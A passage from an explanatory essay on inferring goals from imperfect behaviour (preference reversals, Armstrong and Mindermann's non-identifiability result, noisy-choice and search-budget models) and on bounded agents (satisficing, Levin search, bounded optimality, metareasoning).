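| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

They also asked the students to imagine owning each bet and to name the lowest price they would sell it for. Of the 173 students, 127 asked for more money for the long shot every time they chose the safe bet of a pair. No utility function fits both the choice and the prices. Someone who would sell the safe bet for $4 but the long shot only for $6 values the long shot more, and so should choose it.

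The usual explanation is that people use different methods to answer the two questions. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning, but when they name a price, they start from the amount they could win and do not reduce it enough. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of recalling one they already have.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to explain it away with experiments that, for example, paid people according to their answers, but they reported in 1979 that it persisted.

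Plott later argued that people can discover stable preferences through practice and feedback. In a 1990 experiment, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people who gave inconsistent answers, taking money from them each time. The inconsistency almost disappeared after a few rounds, which shows that people can learn to be consistent when inconsistency costs them money. But they could have become consistent by changing either answer, so they may not have had a preference to discover.

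### When judging the outcome is the easier half

People can easily judge an outcome when they can check it directly. An aspiring comedian can hear whether the audience laughs, and a commuter can time a journey. Aristotle's description fits these cases well, because the difficulty is in finding a joke or a route.

It also helps to have only one goal. A patient who wants to recover needs to know which treatment is more likely to work, but not how much recovery is worth compared with everything else. Someone who has to divide their time between a career and a family also needs to know how much each matters, and people judge that much less reliably than they judge which outcomes are good.

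Some of the largest decisions are easy to carry out, but their outcomes are hard to judge. A person can accept a job in another city with one email, but whether life there will be better depends on years of experiences they have not had, and on how they weigh salary against friends, which they may never have had to do. More planning will not settle this, but a month in the city might, because they would learn about their own preferences as well as about the city.

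## Inferring what a poor planner wants

A chess player who wants to win may not know which move to make. Somebody watching the game can see the moves but not the player's goal. If we know a strong player's goal, we can predict the result without being able to predict the moves. But we can't infer a weak player's goal from the moves alone.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagined a game between Garry Kasparov and Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world title. An amateur trying to predict either player's next move can only guess whichever move seems best, and that guess would be the same for both players. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore helps the amateur predict the result but not his moves. The game will probably end in one of the vast number of positions where Kasparov has won.

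In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict a single turn, and you would predict the same if your friend lived in another part of the city. To make this prediction, you need to know that your friend wants to get you there, plans well enough to do it and knows the roads. You can't predict the outcome from skill alone. If Kasparov were trying to let a child win, his skill would make you more confident that he would lose.

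Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. The name comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character and found that he couldn't. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, as a program becomes more capable, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

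Unpredictable moves alone are not a reason to expect a player to win. Arbital describes a hypothetical player called RandomBlue. In each position, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue would choose each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about each player's next move, but you should expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose. Suppose that in every position you give a total probability of 10% to moves that are blunders, because you can't rule out that they are strong. Deep Blue will avoid nearly all of these moves, but RandomBlue has only a 1.5% chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder.

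A surprising move should therefore change your expectations in opposite directions depending on who made it. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you have probably missed something and your position is worse than you believed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. If you know nothing about a player, you can't tell whether a baffling move is a good one or a mistake.

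Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay saw nothing remarkable in predicting that Kasparov will win without predicting his moves. One said that a thermostat set to 20°C lets us predict a room's temperature but not when the heating will come on. The comparison is fair, since a thermostat also does whatever brings about a particular result. Another reader mentioned a pinball, which ends up in the hole at the bottom whatever path it takes. But we could work out where the ball will end up from a probability for each bounce, and we couldn't work out that Kasparov will win from a probability for each of his moves.

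### Did the novice mean to lose the queen?

Suppose a novice moves a queen to a square where a bishop can take it. The novice may not have noticed the bishop, or may have wanted to lose, perhaps to end a dull game, and an observer can't tell which from the move alone.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer goals from behaviour. It represents a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A reward function can be more detailed than a utility function over outcomes, because it can reward individual actions.

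Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treated the planner as a function, p, that turns a reward function, R, into a policy, π, so p(R) = π. They assumed that the observer already knows the whole policy, which here means what the novice would do in every possible position. The observer then has to find the planner and the reward function that produced it.

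One explanation is that the novice wants to win but overlooks attacks along diagonals. Armstrong and Mindermann described three others that would fit any policy at all:

| Planner | Reward function | Why the novice lost the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the novice's policy whatever the goal is | 0 for every action | The novice wants nothing in particular |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the novice does, 0 for anything else | The novice wanted to make exactly that move |
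| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the novice does, 0 for anything else | The novice wanted to make any other move, and always does what they want least |

We can also reverse both the planner and the goal in any sensible explanation and get the same behavior. Let −p be the planner that does with each goal what p would do with the reverse of that goal. If p and R together produce the novice's policy, then so do −p and −R, because the two reversals cancel. In the reversed explanation, the novice wants to lose but plays the way a careless player would when trying to win.

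Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So even a complete record of what the novice would do doesn't rule out any goal.

This could matter a great deal to somebody who wants to help. An earlier theorem about corrupted rewards implies that any policy a helper follows will do very badly under some reward function. Its shortfall from the best possible result will be at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

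Other ambiguities in inferring goals are less serious. Doubling every reward changes no decision, so it doesn't matter that we can't detect it. If an agent plans perfectly, we can often narrow down its goal by watching it in more environments. But the novice's policy already covers every position, so we have no further behavior to observe.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, does not solve the problem, even though it may seem much simpler to suppose that the novice wants to win and overlooks diagonals than to invent a reward for every move they make.

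They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Suppose a short program can reproduce all of the novice's moves by looking for a win and ignoring some diagonals. The greedy planner's reward function can run this same program and give 1 to the move it outputs, so it doesn't need a list of moves. The planner that picks the highest reward adds only a few more lines, so the greedy explanation is short if the sensible one is.

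The general argument has the same form. If a planner and a reward function fit the novice, applying the planner to the reward function gives the novice's policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The three explanations in the table are only slightly longer than that program, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing the signs of a sensible explanation also adds very little length.

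Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than these. It has to specify how much of the behaviour in every situation comes from desire and how much from error, and the policy does not contain this information. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify exactly how much of each price was due to the number. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

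But even if the sensible explanation were as short as the others, simplicity would give us no reason to choose between them. Penalising explanations that take a long time to run doesn't help either. The greedy planner seems slower than the indifferent planner because it runs the novice's policy once for each legal move to find the one with the highest reward, while the indifferent planner runs it only once. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a greedy planner could avoid the extra work by reading the reward function's code.

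The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" encodes the sensible explanation, but they would have to know that explanation first.

### What people assume about each other

People often agree about what someone else wants and whether that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they called "normative assumptions" because observation alone cannot supply them. In chess, for example, most of us assume that beginners want to win, that a distant bishop is easy to miss, and that somebody who groans after losing a queen regrets it.

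We can learn from asking the novice what they want only if we assume that they are honest and know their own goals. Without that assumption, each explanation in the table fits the answer as well as it fits the moves, because the answer is also part of the novice's behaviour.

In some cases it might help to look at how an agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagined Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only four tens would beat it, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. If she wants money, she probably called because the cards make four tens very unlikely. But if she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, she may have called because his confidence convinced her that he has them. Her reasoning is sensible in both cases, even though the two goals are opposites.

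If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But we would have to be sure that the number labelled as her chance of winning represented that chance, and human brains don't have such labels.

### Why more data does not separate mistakes from goals

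Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolated the same difficulty in what he called the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought this problem was still wide open, even though it leaves out the usual difficulties of data collection and computation.

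Christiano argued that a perfect model of a novice chess player would lose the queen whenever the novice did. An accurate model of behaviour is enough for a machine that only has to imitate the novice or match a human expert. To do better than the person it learns from, a machine needs information about which parts of their behaviour to copy and which to correct. A description of the person's mistakes provides that information, which is why Christiano called it "the main affair".

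Ordinary machine learning can't find that description by choosing the model that predicts best, because models can predict the same behaviour equally well while dividing it differently into goals and mistakes. Christiano suspected that writing the description by hand would be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Cognitive scientists might instead find that the question of what someone wants has no definite answer, as seems possible for people who choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

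Christiano accepted that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thought it could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### Treating mistakes as random noise

The most common simple model of errors is the noisy-choice, or Boltzmann, model. It assumes that people can choose any action but are more likely to choose better ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's value if the person acts perfectly afterward. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and when β is very large, the person almost always picks the best one.

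Suppose the novice can make a move that keeps the queen and gives a 60% chance of winning, or one that loses the queen and gives a 10% chance. With β = 4, a novice who wants to win will lose the queen 12% of the time, and one who wants to lose the game will lose it 88% of the time. Losing the queen is about 7.4 times as likely for someone who wants to lose. An observer who began 99% sure that the novice wanted to win would still be 93% sure after seeing the novice lose the queen once. After seeing it three times, the observer would be 80% sure that the novice wanted to lose.

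The observer wrongly treats the three losses as separate accidents. If the novice has not learned to check diagonals, they will keep making the same error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who found that the noisy-choice model can give wrong results for this reason when mistakes repeat.

The noisy-choice model is still safer than assuming that people always choose the best action. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that inference based on perfect choice cannot tolerate any departure from it, whereas inference based on noisy choice can tolerate many kinds of error.

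However, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal. The discount factor is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Suppose a person chooses a reward of 10 now over a prize they would receive in 50 steps. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.99 will conclude that the prize is worth less than 17 to that person. If the true factor is 0.95, the person is more impatient than the observer assumed, and the prize could be worth up to 130 to them.

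### Inferring how long an agent searches

The noisy-choice model also doesn't account for how hard a good action is to find. It assigns the same probability to two mistakes that lose equally valuable pieces, even if a player could avoid one by looking one move ahead but would have to look five moves ahead to avoid the other.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) replaced the random noise with a limit on search. Their example is an agent in a maze with a blue star and an orange star. The agent goes to the blue star when it is the only one, and to the orange star when both are available and easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to find, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the orange star is no further away than before. No reward function would make all of these choices optimal, but they make sense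 for an agent that prefers the orange star and can look only a few steps ahead. Someone who worked this out could help the agent by telling it which way to turn first.

The model infers the agent's rewards and its search budget together. For each possible budget, it calculates how likely an agent with a given set of rewards would be to take the observed actions, then looks for the combination of rewards and budget that fits best. Running a separate search for every budget could take far too long, so Jacob and colleagues assume that the agent uses an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any moment and still give an answer. A search 20 steps deep passes through every smaller depth, so a single run shows what the agent would do with each budget up to 20 steps.

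They tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different reward. The agents judged a position by a formula that combined the rewards of the exits with their distances. They searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and were more likely to move towards better positions. The model had to predict their next moves in situations it had not seen:

| Model | Moves predicted correctly |
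|---|---|
| No search | 5% |
| Fixed search of 20 steps | 16% |
| Noisy choice | 20% |
| Inferred search budget | 44% |

The model also recovered the search budgets almost perfectly, so most of its errors probably came from wrong estimates of the rewards. Under the noisy-choice model, an agent that looked one step ahead did not differ significantly from one that looked 20 steps ahead.

The test conditions were ideal because the model assumed exactly the planning method that produced the data. The 20% for noisy choice is also a low baseline, since guessing at random among the four directions would be right about 25% of the time.

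The advantage was much smaller for human behaviour. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, inferring a budget made almost no difference to how well the model predicted the intended colour. In chess, Jacob and colleagues modelled players as using Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, and inferred how many steps of search players of different ratings used. This model predicted 44.17% of moves. A model that instead varied how readily the search explored new moves predicted 43.77%, and one that imitated human moves without searching predicted 42.06%.

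As one would expect, the inferred budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents and in games with more time. But the chess experiment does not show that the method can infer goals, because the researchers assumed that everyone was trying to win.

The inference is possible because Jacob and colleagues assume they know how the agent plans, except for how long it searches. In the maze, they assume the agent looks for good exits rather than bad ones, and they know its search method and the formula it uses to judge positions. They also attach rewards only to the exits, which rules out a reward for whatever move the agent happens to make. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since the agent's movements could not show that the assumptions were right. A person who abandons any route that begins with a large loss, as people did in one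 of the planning experiments, does not plan this way. Someone using the model might mistake that habit for a short search or a lack of interest in the reward.

### Models of limited planners since 2025

Recent work uses more realistic assumptions about how people and machines plan. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a way for robots to learn tasks from a few demonstrations. The method represents each possible intention as a short program, which can include intermediate goals and their order. It then tests how well each program explains the demonstrations, assuming the demonstrator has a limited ability to plan both the order of the steps and the physical movements.

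In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) tried to infer what people fail to notice. A driver who passes close to a cyclist may not care about the cyclist or may not have seen them, and a method that models only rewards can't distinguish the two. They applied their method to simulated drivers in scenarios taken from real traffic, so the paper doesn't yet show that the method works on people.

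Another approach is to learn from examples how agents pursue each of several possible goals. *GRAIL* (2026) does this for goal recognition, the task of deciding which of a known set of goals an agent is pursuing. If agents usually take a roundabout route to one goal, the system learns to treat that route as evidence for that goal. Older methods, which expect nearly optimal behaviour, treat the detour as noise. These methods did better than *GRAIL* only when the examples were perfect or there were very few possible goals. Learning from examples avoids the need to model mistakes, but it requires examples of behaviour for each goal, so somebody must already have judged what those agents were trying to do.

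Observers can also choose which situations to watch. If players who look one, two and three moves ahead would all make the same move in some position, an observer can't use that move to infer how far ahead a player looks. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) presents a method for choosing environments where people with different planning limits would behave differently. This makes those limits easier to infer, but only among the types of planner the observer has considered.

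Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, allowed a person's planning depth to change from moment to moment. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model has one reward function and several planners, which count rewards over different numbers of steps and roughly estimate what comes later. It learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. The researchers compared how often different methods predicted people's actions correctly:

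| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, with no limit on planning depth | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Planning depth that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without inferring a goal | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Imitation predicted people best, but as Christiano argued, it doesn't show which actions were mistakes. The varying-depth model also predicted much better than the standard method, but inferred similar goals. Their inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, not far from the agreement between separate runs of the same method. The similarity between the two methods' results doesn't show that either found what people wanted, since both could be wrong in the same way.

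The inferred goals were at least not just a copy of people's behaviour. Kim and colleagues compared stepping forward with standing still in ten kinds of situation on the crossing task. The inferred reward favoured stepping forward in all ten, but people stood still more often than they stepped forward in six. In the model, waiting for a gap in the traffic is therefore part of a plan to get across, not something people want for its own sake.

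## Agents that know their goal but cannot compute the best action

Unlike an observer, who has to infer a planner's goal from its behaviour, a designer usually starts with the goal and needs a planner that can achieve it. Suppose the designer has a correct utility function that can score any plan in a microsecond. An agent using this function could score every possible plan of 20 yes-or-no choices in about a second, but scoring every plan of 100 choices would take 40 million billion years.

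### Stopping at an option that is good enough

An agent that cannot compute the best action can satisfice, which means choosing one that is good enough. Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed that people set an aspiration level, the lowest result they would find satisfactory, and take the first option that reaches it.

Simon's example is somebody selling a house who would accept $15,000 or more. The seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon noted that offers may come one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next.

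The right aspiration level then depends on what it costs to keep looking. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and costs the seller $200 in advertising and delay:

| Lowest price the seller accepts | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average left after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 2 | $17,500 | $17,100 |
| $18,000 | 5 | $19,000 | $18,000 |
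| $19,500 | 20 | $19,750 | $15,750 |

The best threshold is $18,000. If the seller has an offer of that amount, the next offer has a one-in-five chance of being higher, and when it is higher, the average difference is $1,000. Waiting for the next offer therefore gains the seller $200 on average, which equals the cost of waiting.

To calculate this threshold, the seller has to know the range of likely offers. A seller using Simon's aspiration level doesn't need to know this, because the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A seller who began by insisting on $21,000 would never get an acceptable offer and would have to lower the price, but would not necessarily end up near $18,000.

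In the version of the paper published in 1955, Simon also applied the idea to chess. A player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, then checks the opponent's replies. The player needs only a good move, so the search can stop once one is found. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side would give about 10^24 legal sequences, but he had to examine fewer than 100. The method saves work only if a player can recognise a fair share of the won positions as won.

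### Running every program at once

An aspiration level determines when an agent stops searching but gives no guidance on where to search. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method that works without such guidance, as long as there is a fast way to check a proposed answer.

Suppose you have two programs that might solve a problem, and you don't know which is faster. If you run both at half speed and check whatever they produce, you will have an answer in at most twice the time the faster one needs. *Algorithmic Information Theory* presents Levin's search as an extension of this idea to all possible programs.

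There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all have equal shares of the time. A program that is l bits long gets a share of 2^−l, which is 1/1,024 for a 10-bit program. The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the shares from adding up to more than 1. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes how an ordinary computer can do this in rounds:

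1. Set a budget of T steps for the round, starting with T = 2.
2. Take each program whose length l is at most log₂ T bits, run it for up to T × 2^−l steps, and check its output.
3. If an output passes the check, stop. Otherwise, double T and begin another round.

Suppose a 10-bit program can solve the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. The search gives this program one step in every 1,024, so it finds the answer within roughly a million steps. If the search works in rounds, it takes about two million steps, because it restarts the programs each round.

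A 100-bit program that also takes 1,000 steps gets only one of every 2^100 steps in the search, so the search would need about 10^33 steps. That would take 40 million years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. Yet 100 bits is very short for a program, about the length of a dozen typed characters.

By Levin's theorem, if any program of length l solves a problem in t steps, including the check, his search takes at most 2^l × t steps. Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that this makes it the fastest method for such problems, within a factor that is typically large but depends on the length of the program, not the size of the problem. If some undiscovered program can solve subset sum problems in time that grows with the square of the input size, the time Levin's search takes to find a solution also grows with the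 square. So if P equals NP, we already have a polynomial-time method for finding answers to subset sum problems that have one, although we don't know which program it would use.

The theorem is about how fast the time grows, so it ignores constant factors such as 2^100. Hutter warned that the standard notation for growth rates can be severely misleading, because it treats 10^42 as equivalent to 1. The factor of 2^100 comes from not knowing which program to run. Anyone who already had the 100-bit program could get the answer in 1,000 steps.

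Levin's search also needs the fast check, because it has to test the output of a vast number of programs. It can't find the best chess move unless there is a fast way to confirm that a move is best. Hutter designed an algorithm that avoids this requirement by searching for mathematical proofs that a program solves the problem and finishes within a stated time. The algorithm runs the program with the best time limit proven so far, and on large problems it takes about five times that limit. But it first has to find the proof, and for a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's bound on this extra work is over 10^300 steps.

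A more practical way to reduce the computation is to reuse earlier solutions, as Ray Solomonoff suggested in 1985. Chedid thinks this work deserves more attention. Suppose a 100-bit program consists of five pieces that the agent has already found while solving other problems. If the agent can refer to each piece by a four-bit name, the program shrinks to 20 bits, and the factor falls from 2^100 to about a million. According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the first practical versions of universal search, partly by reusing subroutines and training on problems of increasing difficulty.

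### The best program a machine can run

A chess program that searches until it is certain of the best move will lose on time. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observed that artificial intelligence research had mostly studied programs like this, which eventually produce the right choice but may take 10^50 times too long. They proposed a different standard, bounded optimality. An agent meets it if no other program that its machine could run would do better on average. Their formal definition of the best program is:

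l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine and L_M is the set of programs it can run. **E** is a set of environments the agent might face, with a probability for each. V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility when M runs program l in those environments, and "argmax" selects the program with the highest V. The definition accounts for thinking time because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. For example, a chess program that exceeds its time limit loses the game, which lowers V.

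A computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold any one of about 2^67,000,000 programs. At least one of these would score best on average in tournament games against a given group of grandmasters. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they could not yet say which one.

They applied the standard to programs because a designer controls the program. Judging each move separately would require the agent to find the best move every time, which no program can do within the time limit. Judging how well the agent thinks about each move doesn't solve the problem, because finding the most useful sequence of computations can take longer than finding a good move. The best program for a machine may play some bad moves. Preventing a particular blunder might require an extra test in every position, and the time spent on that test might lose more games than the test saves.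 So a single blunder does not show that the machine could run a better program.

The agent does not need to contain the utility function. The function is part of V, which the designer uses to compare programs, and the definition does not restrict what the winning program contains. A Nim program that follows Bouton's rule wins without scoring any outcomes. Its code gives instructions for changing binary digits and does not state a goal. A designer who can score outcomes with little computation therefore still has to decide whether the agent should spend time scoring them.

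### Sorting mail before the next letter arrives

Russell and Subramanian worked out bounded-optimal programs for a simple mail-sorting machine. It reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. When the next letter arrives, the machine must act at once to avoid a jam, using the best answer it has so far. It scores 1 for the right bin and 0 for the wrong one. It can also send a letter it can't read to a reject bin.

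The machine has several procedures for reading postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. If it knows when the next letter will arrive, the best program runs the most accurate procedure that will finish by then. If it doesn't know, it may do better to run several procedures in turn.

In one of their numerical examples, three procedures have average scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 when they finish, and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds:

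| Program | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

The most accurate procedure finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time, so it is not the best choice. Running the 2-second procedure first provides an answer if the deadline comes early, but it delays the better answer, and here the two effects cancel out. If the 2-second procedure scored 0.3, the sequence would score 0.30 and beat any procedure run alone.

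Russell and Subramanian then simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks. When letters arrived every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence also coped better when arrival times became more variable.

A designer may not know how much time the agent will have. The machine can then run the best program for a one-second deadline, followed by the best for two seconds, four seconds and so on. Russell and Subramanian showed that this sequence, run on a machine four times as fast, does at least as well as the best program for the actual deadlines.

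These results cover only programs that consist of a fixed sequence of procedures. For anything like chess, the definition gives a standard but no way to find the program that meets it. Much like the beginner who can recognise checkmate, a designer can estimate how good a program is by letting it play, but still has to search an enormous set of programs for a better one.

### Deciding what to compute next

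A program can also use some of its time to decide what to compute, which researchers call metareasoning. According to *Selecting Computations* (2014), James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed in 1968 that an agent could treat this choice like any other decision, and Good wanted to use the idea to control search in chess.

The central quantity is the value of a computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

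Suppose a chess player can choose between a quiet move with a 60% chance of winning and a sacrifice whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 70% or 30%. If the player works out which it is, half the time they will choose the sacrifice and gain 10 percentage points, so working it out raises their chance of winning by 5 points on average. If the sacrifice's chance could only be 55% or 45%, working it out would gain nothing, because the player would choose the quiet move either way.

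An agent that considers one computation at a time can stop too early. Suppose it estimates that the sacrifice has a 50% chance of working, and two separate calculations could each raise or lower that estimate by 8 points. Neither calculation alone can raise the estimate above 60%, so each seems worthless. But there is a one-in-four chance that both will raise it, to 66%. An agent that considered every combination of computations would find such cases, but it would take much longer.

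In *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013, first presented in 1995), Horvitz and Klein studied when to act on a theorem before a program has finished proving it. Their program tests whether a conclusion follows from premises by looking for a counterexample, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The conclusion does not follow if the program finds one, and is proved to follow if the program searches every possibility without finding one.

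They ran the program on 750 random problems, and the conclusion followed in 30% of them. When it did not follow, the program usually found a counterexample early, and only 20% of these cases were still unresolved after 40% of the search. So if the program reaches that point without finding a counterexample, the probability that the conclusion follows rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.68. When the program first sorted the problem to make counterexamples easier to find, the probability at the same point was 0.84.

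Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take an action that gains 10 if the conclusion follows and loses 10 if it does not. If the probability that the conclusion follows is 0.68, acting immediately gains 3.6 on average. If the agent finished the search first, it would act only when the conclusion followed, and would gain 6.8 on average. It should therefore finish the search if it would lose less than 3.2 from the delay. If it would lose more than that, it might still gain from searching a little further.

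This calculation requires a measure of progress. Horvitz and Klein chose a theorem-proving method in which the program can calculate the fraction of possibilities it has covered. Other theorem provers keep deriving new statements without indicating how close they are to finishing.

### How hard it is to choose computations well

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm considered three versions of the problem of choosing the best computations, and proved that this choice can itself be very hard.

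The first concerns a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities before the trucks leave at 5 a.m. It has an anytime algorithm that improves the routes for one city at a time, and it knows exactly how much money each extra hour will save in each city. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, the best use of five hours is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, the company should spend all of them on the third city and save 4, so one extra hour can change the whole plan. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. It is easy if each additional hour always saves less than the one before, but many algorithms need setup time before they produce any improvement.

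In the second version, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, or not dig at all. It has time for only some of the tests that could show what is there. With five units of time, it should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver or for copper if it does not. Deciding which test to run first is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even when each option needs only one simple test.

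In the third version, a robot is at the edge of a gap, which might be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, but if it has time for two, it should start by dropping an object and listening for it to land. The best first test therefore depends on how many tests the robot has time for. This problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as working out which player can win from an arbitrary Hex position on a large board.

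Conitzer and Sandholm showed that an agent cannot always find the best allocation of its thinking time, but they did not intend this as an argument against metareasoning. A rough allocation may still be much better than none. For one class of planning problems, *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) found that metareasoning is at most polynomially harder than planning, but still takes appreciably longer than planning itself. In such cases an agent would do better to use a rule that takes little computation, such as one that extrapolates from how quickly its plan has been improving.

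### Measuring search in bits

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) replaced the details of particular programs with a general measure of search. Suppose an agent draws options at random, without tracking which it has already tried, until it hits a target. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p draws on average, so a target with a probability of 1/1,024 takes about 1,024 draws.

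They measured the effort of this search by the logarithm of the number of draws, which is 10 bits here because 2^10 = 1,024. They chose the logarithm so that the effort of successive stages could be added together. Narrowing the options to 1 in 32 takes 5 bits, and narrowing those to 1 in 32 again takes another 5.

When an agent draws options at random until it finds one that is good enough, the number of draws it needs depends on the fraction of options that are good enough, not on the total number. Finding an option in the best 1% takes about 100 draws on average, whether there are a thousand options or a billion. Satisficing can therefore work where a search for the single best option would take too long.

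Ortega and colleagues then described an agent that starts with a habit, Q(x), which gives the probability of choosing each option x without thinking. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P(x). The agent should choose P to make the following quantity as large as possible:

∑ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) ∑ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The first sum is the average utility of the agent's choice. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its habit, in bits (or slightly larger units if the logarithms are natural), and 1/α is the utility subtracted for each unit. When α is zero, the penalty outweighs any gain from moving away from the habit, so the agent follows it. As α grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best option.

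With natural logarithms, the agent does best by choosing each option x with a probability proportional to Q(x) × exp(αU(x)). If the habit Q treats all options equally, this is the noisy-choice model that researchers use to infer people's goals. In that model the randomness represents mistakes, whereas here it is part of the best strategy for an agent whose use of information is penalized.

Suppose one of 1,024 options is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. An agent can choose each option with the right probability by drawing options at random, always accepting the good one and accepting each of the others with a small probability. If that small probability is 1/1,023, the agent gets the good option half the time and makes about 512 draws on average. If it accepts only the good option, it makes about 1,024 draws on average.

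The second sum falls much further, from 10 bits to about 4. It measures how much the agent's choices have changed, not how long the search took. The combination of a lock with two 32-way dials represents 10 bits whether or not the dials click, but the clicks cut the search from about 1,024 random draws to at most 64 tries. A designer who cares about running time should therefore count the steps of the search itself.

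### Deciding how to decide

An agent that weighs the cost of thinking has to think to do so, which has its own cost. If it weighs that cost too, it incurs another, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues describe an agent that would take too long to maximise U(π) over all policies π, so it maximises U(π) − C(π) instead, where C(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. The new problem is usually harder, and its objective leaves out the cost of solving it.

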